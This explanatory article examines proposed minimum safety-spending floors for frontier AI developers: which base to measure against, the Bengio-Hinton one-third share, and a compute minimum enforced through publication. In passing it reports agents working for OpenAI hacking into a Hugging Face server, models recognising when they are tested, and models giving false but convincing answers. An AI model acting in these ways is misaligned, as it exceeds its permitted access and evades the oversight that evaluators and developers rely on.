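# Minimum safety-spending requirements for AI developers, and how spending targets drift from their purpose

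## What a safety-spending floor is and what the law requires now

A safety-spending floor is a rule that an AI developer must devote at least a stated share of its resources to safety. Proposed floors would apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters argue that companies racing to build stronger models will spend too little on safety unless the law requires them to spend more. Critics reply that a company can report the required percentage without making its models any safer. Neither the European Union nor the United States imposes a floor on AI developers, so the idea is untested. However, governments have set minimum shares in other fields, including health insurance and defence, and those rules offer some evidence of how an AI floor might work.

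### Where a frontier developer's resources go

The largest cost is usually compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That money pays for specialised chips, data centres and electricity.

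*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer should divide its chips among three uses. Capability research is meant to make models more able, by training stronger ones and testing better methods. Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm. The third use is inference, which means running finished models for customers, for example to answer questions or write code. The same chips can do any of these jobs, so an hour of chip time used for safety neither advances the next model nor earns revenue. Developers also pay salaries, marketing costs and fees to business partners, which a floor may or may not take into account.

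### The share and its base

A safety-spending floor is a minimum fraction. The numerator is the work that counts as safety, and the base is the total it is measured against, such as the research budget, all computing power, revenue or staff. Public argument tends to focus on the percentage, which means little without a stated base.

A hypothetical developer has 4,000 employees and yearly revenue of $20 billion. It spends $10 billion on compute, with $6 billion for research and $4 billion for serving customers. Its research budget is $8 billion, which covers the research compute and another $2 billion for salaries and other costs. Its 400 safety staff cost $200 million and use $400 million of compute.

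| Base | Size of the base | Safety work that counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4,000 people | 400 people | 10% |
| Research budget | $8 billion | $600 million | 7.5% |
| Total compute | $10 billion | $400 million | 4% |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $600 million | 3% |

This company does the same safety work in every row. Under a 5 percent floor, it complies if the law counts staff or the research budget. If the law counts compute, it must devote another $100 million of chip time to safety, and if the law counts revenue, it must spend another $400 million on safety.

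The choice also affects how the obligation changes over time, as Anthropic's accounts show. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, while its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. A floor of 5 percent of revenue would have required $58 million of safety spending in the earlier period and about $815 million in the later one. A floor of 5 percent of compute spending would have required about $117 million and then $448 million. Within a year, the revenue floor would have gone from half as demanding as the compute floor to nearly twice as demanding, with no change to the rule. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion,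 which implies that the third quarter brought in more than the first half.

A floor based on revenue would also require no safety spending from a developer with rich investors and no product to sell, however powerful the model it was training.

Headcount is becoming a poor guide to who does the research, although it looks simpler. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in September 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) doing research and engineering at any one time. A floor on staff would not include any of these agents. A floor on compute would include them, since they run on chips, but it would undercount safety work that needs many people and little computing, such as interviewing outside experts about how criminals might misuse a model.

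Basing the floor on the research budget best fits the worry that safety lags behind capability, because required safety spending then grows with research. Total compute also includes the chips used to serve customers, so a floor based on it would require a developer with booming sales to expand safety work even if its research stood still. That makes sense if widely used models create their own risks, but is harder to justify otherwise.

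Even "total compute" needs a definition. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains the research group's estimates for five large developers, counts the computing power each company uses. This can differ from what the company owns, because some companies rent from cloud providers. A legislator would have to choose between counting use and counting ownership, and between measuring in dollars and measuring in chips.

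### What outsiders know about current shares

Gan collects several estimates of how compute spending is split between research and serving customers, and they vary a good deal from year to year. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. For Anthropic, they estimated about 60 percent in 2025.

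Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, now gives a firmer bound. Gan calculates from its financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent includes free use of Claude and the company's internal use as well as research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most $640 million of the half-year bill, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and internal use together. Paying customers' share might well have been larger if Anthropic had had more chips, since the company reports that demand exceeds its available compute.

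Outsiders know much less about the part that goes to safety. Anthropic offered a figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, but accounts of the post differ on what the figure covers. Gan reports that about 6 percent of research compute went to safety, which the company estimated for one week using best-effort labels. Ghaffary reports that between 6 and 12 percent of computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring AI agents is different from researching how to make them safer, and research compute is only part of a company's computing resources. A regulator would need to establish what the labels covered before holding Anthropic to either number.

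If the week was typical and the lower figure, 6 percent, applied to everything Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, safety would have taken about $360 million. That is 4 percent of the company's total compute and a little over 2 percent of its revenue. Both assumptions are generous, so this is better read as an illustration of the base problem than as an estimate of Anthropic's effort.

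No frontier developer appears to publish an independently audited safety share. Gan drew his split between customers and other uses from the registration statement but had to take his safety figure from the September post. He quotes Anthropic as saying that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and he concludes that developers do not yet keep the accounts an audit would need. OpenAI has also stated safety shares, including a 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, but none appears to have been independently audited.

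Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes a post in which Anthropic proposed that developers track how much compute they devote to AI research and development. If companies did this and let outsiders check the totals, a safety-spending floor could be set as a percentage of that compute, but there would still be no measure of how much of it goes to safety.

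Some researchers have tried to work around the missing accounts by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify each research output as safety or non-safety by its title, then estimates each company's safety share over time. It warns against directly comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because listing a paper in an index differs from putting a post on the front page of a company's website. Publication counts also reflect what a company chooses to publish, and they give a short post the same weight as a year-long project.

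### Input rules, outcome rules and Goodhart's law

A safety-spending floor is an input rule, which governs what a company spends or does. An outcome rule governs the result, for example by limiting the risk a company may create. In food hygiene, an input rule could require restaurants to spend 3 percent of their revenue on cleaning, while an outcome rule could set a maximum bacteria count for the kitchen counter. Inspectors can measure bacteria, but nobody has an equally good way to measure the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. Much of the appeal of an input rule for AI comes from that gap, since an accountant can at least look for spending.

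The standard worry about input rules is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once authorities hold people to it. A safety share that reflects a company's effort fairly well today could stop doing so once the law punishes a low one, because the company then has a reason to raise the figure in the cheapest way it can.

An outcome rule has the same problem. If regulators judged risk by a set of tests, developers could train their models to pass those tests. The two kinds of rule differ in what a company would be tempted to distort and how easily a regulator could notice.

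### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act) sets a numerical share of spending, compute or staff for safety. Neither do the two principal federal texts in the United States, the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use, but none of these laws or federal texts has adopted the proposal.

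The laws mostly require procedures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and identifies four duties they all share. A developer must adopt a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, take measures against those risks, and publish the framework, redacted if necessary. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Legislators in both states at some stage included compulsory outside evaluation but later removed it. Illinois kept a compulsory audit in SB 315. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act covers a wider range of harms than the American laws and includes a duty to provide adequate resources for managing risk, but it does not specify an amount.

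These are already input rules, since they govern what a company does, but they set no quantities. A developer with ten safety researchers and one with a thousand could both comply by publishing an adequate framework and following it.

Congress has considered going further on inspection. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire licensed independent verifiers to judge whether their measures are adequate to address catastrophic risks, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. The same two members introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. That bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. This power comes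 closer to an outcome rule than anything in the state laws, although it would apply only in an emergency.

The two federal texts also differ in how far they would let states set their own spending floors. The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and a spending floor would very probably count as one. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules only on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On its face, that would leave a state free to set a floor, though perhaps not to require the published accounts and outside audits needed to enforce it.

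In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies made voluntary commitments to monitor their models, maintain internal controls and let independent auditors assess those controls. But Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

The numerical thresholds in these laws determine which companies are covered. The state laws and the federal draft define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations, and they use revenue to identify the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act also considers spending on AI development, and its heavier duties start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending over 36 months. That spending counts however a company's accountants classify it. A legislator who wanted a safety-spending floor could therefore base it on a measure already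 in these texts, such as compute, revenue or development spending, but none of the texts defines which spending counts as safety.

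## The case for a fixed minimum share

The minimum share with the most prominent backers is one third. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published in October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the methods behind modern AI. Their co-authors included the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

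Bengio, Hinton and colleagues kept the figure in the revised version of their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They also said more about what the money should buy. Part of it would go to making models reliably safe, for example by learning how to oversee a model that can produce false but convincing answers. The rest would pay for tools regulators need, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and for defences against people who misuse AI. The list also includes work on bias, so their idea of safety is fairly broad.

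A week after the first version, scientists from China and the West issued a similar call. They had met near Oxford for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, and CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their statement in English and Chinese. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed it, but Hinton did not. In the English text, they ask leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" on safety, which leaves open whether the third is a share of funding. In the Chinese text, they ask developers to promise a third of their research and development *funding*.

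### Voluntary commitment or legal duty

All three texts ask for a voluntary commitment. The Dialogue's signatories recommended "mandatory registration" of powerful models and wanted governments to require independent audits, but they only "call on" developers to commit the money. Similarly, the *Science* paper said regulators "should mandate" whistleblower protections and incident reporting, but addressed its one-third request to companies and funders. TIME blurred this distinction by listing the one-third share among the paper's recommendations to governments.

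Hinton has gone further than the texts he signed. In June 2024 he said that companies should use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). He doubted that any company would do this alone, but thought a requirement might be feasible if "all of them had to do it". The same month he told a Toronto conference that governments should force developers to run safety experiments, as Web Summit's *Governments should force AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* reports. A year later he put the figure at "like a third" of computing power, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*.

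California may be the first place to debate a legal minimum. State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW gives no percentage. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a minimum passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028.

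| Proposal | Minimum safety share | Base | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | One third | AI research and development budget | Voluntary |
| International Dialogue, 2023 | One third | AI research and development funding | Voluntary |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 20 to 30 percent | Computing resources | Voluntary or required |
| Hinton, 2025 | About a third | Computing power | Not specified |
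| Becker's bill, 2026 | Not reported | Research | Required |

### Where the third comes from

Neither version of the paper contains a calculation that leads to one third. The paper describes that share as "comparable to" what companies spend on capabilities, so the idea is to spend roughly as much on making AI safer as on making it stronger. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

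Those two figures differ by more than they seem to. If a developer spends *r* dollars on safety for every dollar on capability, and nothing on other research, its safety share is *r* / (1 + *r*). One-to-one spending therefore gives a share of one half, while a share of one third means only 50 cents of safety work for each dollar of capability work. With a one-third share, safety spending would equal capability spending only if another third of the budget went to other research, such as adapting finished models for customers. The authors probably wanted safety spending of the same order as capability spending, and chose a simple fraction to express it.

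They also wanted to show how far away a third was, so the 2024 version adds an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. The University of Oxford (2024) repeated the figure in its press release. But it is a share of all AI papers, including those from universities, so it is weak evidence about company budgets. The 6 percent of research compute that Gan reports for Anthropic is also far below a third. That figure is newer and closer to what a floor would regulate, although it covers one company for one week.

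### Why developers would spend too little

The basic economic argument is that most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people outside the company. In 2023, Bengio and colleagues compared developers to manufacturers that save money by releasing waste into rivers.

Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point by spending $500 million more on safety research. On average, the research would save society $2 billion, so it is well worth doing. But a company can lose no more than it is worth. If the developer would go bankrupt after $20 billion of damage, the research would save it only $200 million on average, and a company that cares only about profit would not spend $500 million to save that much.

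The *Science* paper also supports making developers liable for the harm they cause. Liability would narrow the gap but not close it for the largest accidents, because a bankrupt company cannot compensate anyone. Supercar Blondie's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is 'already conscious'* quotes Hinton as saying on a 2026 podcast that companies have a duty to maximise shareholders' profits "as opposed to legally required to not wipe out human beings".

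Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that moves researchers and chips to safety gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that Google kept its chatbots private while it had a big lead, partly to protect its reputation, and joined the race once OpenAI had released a product as good as its own. He added that Google was not doing much safety work even while it had the lead. This is one former employee's account, and it concerns the timing of releases more than spending. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading developers had set thresholds at which their models would call for caution, then moved them as competition grew.

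### The race in numbers

The following example uses invented figures, in billions of dollars a year. Developers A and B have equal research budgets, and each chooses whether to spend 5 percent or a third of its budget on safety.

If both developers spend 5 percent, each earns 10 before any accident costs. If both spend a third, their products arrive later and each earns 9. If only one spends a third, it falls behind and earns 6, while its rival earns 14. Each developer that spends only 5 percent also raises the risk of an accident, adding 10 in expected damage, of which 2 falls on A, 2 on B (an accident at one company would cost both customers) and 6 on everyone else. With the floor in place, a developer that spends only 5 percent also faces an expected penalty of 5.

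| Choices | Profits without a floor | Profits with a floor | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend 5 percent | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 1 | 12 |
| A spends 5 percent, B a third | A 12, B 4 | A 7, B 4 | 6 |
| A spends a third, B 5 percent | A 4, B 12 | A 4, B 7 | 6 |
| Both spend a third | A 9, B 9 | A 9, B 9 | 0 |

Without a floor, A earns more by spending 5 percent, whatever B does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if B also spends 5 percent, and 12 instead of 9 if B spends a third. B faces the same choice, so both spend 5 percent and earn 6 each, although they could have earned 9 each by spending a third. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why an executive might sincerely want more safety research and still decline to pay for it alone.

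With the floor, A now does better by obeying the rule, earning 4 instead of 1 if B breaks it and 9 instead of 7 if B obeys it. Both developers end up richer than they were without the law, which is why Hinton could suggest that companies might not object. But the expected penalty must exceed 3, because a developer gains 3 by undercutting a rival that obeys. If the regulator catches only half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 6.

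Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that the developers themselves lose fairly little from an accident. If each of them lost more than 5, instead of 2, by spending only 5 percent, both would choose to spend a third without any law. Someone who thinks that one serious accident would ruin the company responsible and badly damage its rivals therefore has less reason to want a required minimum.

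The other assumption is that the law applies to both companies. If B is in a country without a floor and keeps spending 5 percent, A's profit drops from 6 to 4 while B's rises from 6 to 12. Outsiders still benefit, since the expected harm to them falls from 12 to 6, but A's government will face many complaints about lost competitiveness. Hinton argues that governments will be forced to coordinate because no country wants a superintelligence to take over. Bengio also thinks an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, but he told Transformer in February 2026 (*Yoshua Bengio*) that he did not expect that month's AI summit in India to produce treaties.

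The example also assumes that safety spending reduces risk and that developers do not relabel existing work to reach a one-third share. The first assumption is examined more closely in formal models such as Gan's.

### Checking budgets and preparing early

Bengio and colleagues call rigorous risk assessment for frontier AI an open challenge, which is one reason to regulate safety budgets instead. Current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. Testing has since become harder because models increasingly recognise when researchers are studying them, according to Transformer's account of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

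A budget is easier to inspect than a level of risk, though supporters can overstate this advantage. When CBS News asked the major developers how much of their compute went to safety research, none gave a number. Setting up the accounts that an audit would need is hard administrative work, but unlike measuring catastrophic risk, it does not require a scientific breakthrough.

Supporters also argue that safety research has to start well before anyone needs the results. A company can buy chips in months, but it takes years to train researchers and learn which methods work. The *Science* paper argues that the main problems probably won't disappear as models become more capable, and that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Hinton wants researchers to experiment on AI soon, while it is still slightly less intelligent than people, because they have a better chance of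 staying in control then. A floor would give young researchers and universities some confidence that safety jobs will exist. A voluntary budget cannot do this if the company can cut it next quarter.

### Nobody has derived the figure

Critics can fairly call one third a guess. Hinton's figure has ranged from 20 percent to an equal split, and he has applied it to computing power as well as to budgets. For the hypothetical developer in the previous section, a third of the $8 billion research budget is about $2.7 billion, more than four times the $600 million it spends on safety now. Setting the minimum ten percentage points too high or too low would change the required spending by $800 million a year.

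The usual reply is that a legislator can know safety spending should rise without knowing the exact share it should reach. If the right share lies anywhere between 15 and 50 percent, a developer that spends 6 percent is spending too little, and would continue to do so while legislators waited for an exact answer. This is a good argument for raising safety spending, but a weaker one for legally requiring a third. It would equally support a floor of 15 percent, which would cost much less if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

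A fixed share also fits awkwardly with the rest of the *Science* paper. The paper proposes rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows, but a flat third would apply at every level of ability. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments give developers incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer if the automation of AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. Someone would still have to set the threshold, but the government would intervene only when there was evidence of danger.

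### Whether the field could absorb the money

A third of a frontier developer's research spending is enormous by the standards of safety research. Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion over six months, and a third of that is almost $2 billion. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, which $2 billion would cover for more than 23 years. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to build safer AI, began with 15 staff and nearly $30 million in donations, according to Finansavisen's *«AI-gudfar» hevder dagens AI-modeller lyver* (2025). Critics worry that companies will spend the money badly if it arrives much faster than good researchers and ideas.

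Many safety topics are neglected. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted nine company papers on safety evaluations, two on designing models to be safe from the start and none on the safety of many AI agents working together. Two years later, a group of agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Yao, now lists "multi-agent stability" among its principles. However, a long research agenda meets only part of the objection, because it does not guarantee that there are people able to do the research.

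The better reply is that many of the researchers already work for the developers. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold almost 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Developers could therefore meet a floor by moving their own researchers and chips to safety work, without waiting for universities to train more people. Much of the money would pay for computing, which a small team can use in large amounts. AI agents already do research at Anthropic and could do some of this work too, but people would have to check it, because models that produce false but convincing results are one of the problems the research is supposed to solve.

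If developers hired from outside instead, a floor could weaken the groups meant to watch them. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, where an entry-level research economist can earn nearly three times a typical professor's salary. The International Dialogue partly anticipated this problem by asking governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion as companies. A law that copied only the corporate half of the proposal would worsen this loss of researchers.

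The absorption objection is strong against imposing a one-third minimum all at once. It is much weaker against a minimum that starts near current spending and rises over several years, but none of the three texts from 2023 and 2024 includes such a schedule.

### What the signatories have asked for since

Bengio has continued to argue that developers invest too little in safety, including when he launched LawZero in June 2025. In February 2026 he told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Hinton said in August 2025 that technology companies were focused on short-term profits and gave little thought to where AI would end up (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). In the 2026 podcast he again wanted governments to encourage more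 spending on safety, though the report of it mentions no percentage.

Their most recent proposals concern what developers must achieve. On October 13, 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and record each containment failure (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Hinton has also called for developers to have to convince a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with new medicines. Drug companies do "about a billion dollars worth of work" to win approval, he said (Financial Express, *‘Same as pharma’*). Under that system a developer would still spend heavily on safety, but the amount would depend on what it took to satisfy the regulator.

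## The case for a compute minimum enforced by publication

If a law requires a safety share, someone has to decide which research counts towards it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a way to avoid most of those decisions. Developers would have to publish whatever they did with their safety compute, and auditors would check that they had published it, without judging whether it was safety work.

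The AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and progress becomes explosive. Its new proposal answered an open letter from July, in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing AI means delaying when it reaches a given level of ability. The project's staff spent about a week working out how the United States could start on its own, and they call their ideas tentative. Their safety minimum is part of a plan to slow capability research, unlike the one-third share that Bengio and Hinton proposed.

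### Dividing up a developer's compute

The proposal would require a developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for transparent safety research, whose code and results it must publish. That would leave up to 5 percent for capability research, including training new models. The project offers these figures as examples.

Either minimum alone could slow capability research. A customer minimum of 95 percent would leave the same 5 percent for capability research but no compute for safety, and a safety minimum of 95 percent would leave the company almost nothing to sell. With both minimums, developers can keep earning money while doing far more safety research.

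The hypothetical developer from the first section, which spends $10 billion a year on compute, would have to change its spending as follows.

| Use of compute | Now | With both minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Safety research | $0.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Capability and other research | $5.6 billion | $0.5 billion |

Its safety compute would grow more than sixfold and its capability compute would shrink by 91 percent. It would also need customers for another $3 billion of computing. Anthropic would face a larger adjustment, since paying customers and free users together accounted for at most about 34 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The company reports more demand than it can serve, so it could probably sell much of the extra capacity, though perhaps at lower prices. Gan models the separate question of whether safety compute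 should come from customers or from capability research.

A developer could try to turn customer compute back into research. For example, it could sell compute to a friendly company that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data, or it could train new models on records of what its customers do. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. It thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough to catch cheats if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with roughly the access of a senior employee.

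### Publication in place of judgement

According to the project, regulators would probably struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because much work serves both purposes and companies understand it better than outsiders do. The project's alternative, inspired by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, relies on companies' interest in keeping secrets from each other.

Suppose a new training method costs $50 million of compute to develop and would earn its developer $200 million if nobody else had it. A developer that keeps the method private gains $150 million. If it has to publish the method, rivals copy it, competition pushes prices down, and the developer earns perhaps $30 million, for a net loss of $20 million. It therefore has good reason to save its capability research for the 5 percent it can keep private.

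That argument is weaker than it looks, because a company under a safety minimum has to spend the $50 million on published research anyway. It can choose between capability research that earns $30 million and safety research that may earn nothing, so a company that cared only about profit could still choose the capability research.

Publication would discourage developers from passing off capabilities work as safety research. A leading developer that publishes a better method may help its rivals more than itself, and could lose customers to them. This deterrent is weaker for a developer that has already fallen behind, which has less of a lead to protect, and for work that is hard to reuse without the company's other secrets. Publication also makes blatant cheating easy to notice, since anyone could read the code and see that a "safety" project had trained a better coding model. However, the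 rule doesn't ensure that the published safety research is good.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that a compute minimum for safety appeals to him as a complement to other rules, but he saw obvious problems in defining what it would cover. His brief comment does not discuss publication, the project's answer to that problem. Publication is a good answer for most of an auditor's routine work, because checking whether a company has released its code takes much less judgement than deciding why the company wrote it.

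### Starting at 5 percent

The project would begin with a transparent minimum of around 5 percent of compute, low enough that developers would do little harm even if they used all of it for capability research. The hypothetical developer would need only slightly more safety compute than it uses now, but it would have to publish the work. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced useful safety research without too much capability progress, then raise the minimum to something like 25 percent.

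Companies and the government could also pilot a minimum of 5 to 20 percent immediately. The project expects this pilot to bring the greatest direct benefits of all those it suggests. The pilot would also show which publication requirements work, which the project has not settled.

Developers would have to publish the results of everything they ran on transparent compute. They would also have to publish the code, except for categories the regulator had exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture (its basic internal design). A safety researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to an outside auditor, who would decide case by case. Auditors would see the full records of the work and would have instructions to make sure companies published any capability progress.

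These appeals bring back some of the judgement that publication was supposed to remove, because auditors have to recognise capability progress to stop companies from hiding it. But they would have to judge only the material a company wanted to withhold, which is a smaller job than classifying all its research.

A developer could also meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofit safety groups. This would suit a company that did not want to expose its own code, and would help researchers who cannot afford frontier-scale experiments. But nonprofits could not quickly find uses for a quarter of the hypothetical developer's compute, which is worth more than 80 times what Bengio's LawZero started with. They would also lack access to the company's unreleased models unless the company shared them.

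Under another design, which the project considers competitive with its own, developers would keep their safety research private. Auditors would check that it was safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability discoveries in its frontier models. Regulators would adjust the minimum based on those gains. For instance, if a company's safety work mostly produced better products, they might lower its minimum or demand different work.

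Private research could use the company's newest code, and foreign rivals would learn nothing from it. But auditors would have to make the distinction that publication makes unnecessary, and also forecast the commercial value of new discoveries. The company would know far more than the auditors and would want a low estimate. A regulator with skilled auditors might still reasonably choose this design, especially if it worried more about leaks than about being misled.

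### How much capability research would remain

Capability research would effectively get more than the remaining 5 percent of compute, because some safety work also makes models more capable. The project assumes that this spillover would equal another 5 percent, so the total effect would be the same as giving capability research 10 percent and customers the other 90.

More generally, suppose capability research gets a share *c* of compute and safety research gets a share *s*. If each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as *k* units of capability compute, the effective capability share is *c* + *ks*. The project's assumption implies that *k* is one fifth, since 5 percent is a fifth of 25 percent. The table shows how much the effective capability share depends on *k*.

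| Spillover rate (*k*) | Effective capability share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 (the project's assumption) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

In the last row, the safety minimum fails completely because developers use all their safety compute for capability research. Even then, capability research gets only 30 percent of compute, because the other 70 percent goes to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by two of the project's staff, Larsen and Dean (2026), gives an example of a developer that starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research. The customer minimum alone would more than halve that share. Most of the slowing comes from the customer minimum, so a law that copied only the 25 percent safety minimum would lose most of that effect.

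Publication could also make spillover larger than it appears in each company's own accounts. If three equal developers each produce spillover worth 5 percent of their compute and publish it, each can use the discoveries of all three. In the extreme case, where the discoveries never overlap and everyone can use them, each developer would have an effective capability share of 20 percent instead of 10. Real discoveries would overlap a good deal, so the figure would be lower. The project's 5 percent may already allow for some sharing, but it is an assumption that isn't based on measurement.

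Growth in total compute also weakens any fixed share. A developer that cut its effective capability share from 64 percent to 10 percent would be using as much capability compute as before once its total had grown 6.4 times. Anthropic's compute bill grew 3.8 times in the year to the first half of 2026, and at that pace the total would grow 6.4 times in under a year and a half. Few companies could keep growing so fast, and capability compute would also have grown without the rule. But a fixed share does not set a fixed limit on the speed of capability progress, which is one reason the project wants regulators to measure models' abilities and adjust the minimums.

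### Safety research on second-best models

The project concedes that mandatory publication could make safety research less useful. If a company has to release all the code behind an experiment, it may keep its newest methods out of the experiment. Its safety staff might then develop a way to detect deception that works on an older model but fails on the one the company is about to release. The exemptions are meant to prevent this, but each one gives companies another way to hide capability research.

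Some safety results are also dangerous to publish. A team that finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards should tell the developer before it tells the public. Other results are only embarrassing, but a company that must publish every test of its models' misbehaviour has a reason to run fewer tests, or easier ones. Auditors could allow delays for dangerous findings, but would find it much harder to spot a test that a company chose not to run.

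None of this makes publication unworkable, and AI companies used to publish much more than they do today. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI released details of GPT-3's architecture and training in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how a model's abilities depend on its computing power, data and design. They want companies to resume publishing the general science of AI. But their proposal is narrower than a duty to release working code, and competition between developers was less intense in 2020.

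### What foreign rivals would learn

Chinese developers could read everything American companies published without having to publish anything themselves. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this drawback. *AI 2040*, its earlier plan for an agreement between the United States and China, recommended making almost all AI research public. For a rule that binds only American companies, the project recommends publishing only safety research, because releasing everything would be less attractive without Chinese participation.

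Publishing a discovery may help China less than it seems to, because Chinese companies or spies might have obtained it anyway. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described American AI companies as vulnerable to hackers and insiders, who could expose their algorithms and training data. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

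That argument is only partly convincing, because a spy may steal a method late or fail to understand it, while publication gives every developer in the world the method and its documentation at once. Companies can also fix poor security, but they cannot take back a published discovery. The harm from publication would probably be small at a 5 percent minimum with architecture code exempt, but it could be serious at 25 percent, particularly if spillover turned out to be high.

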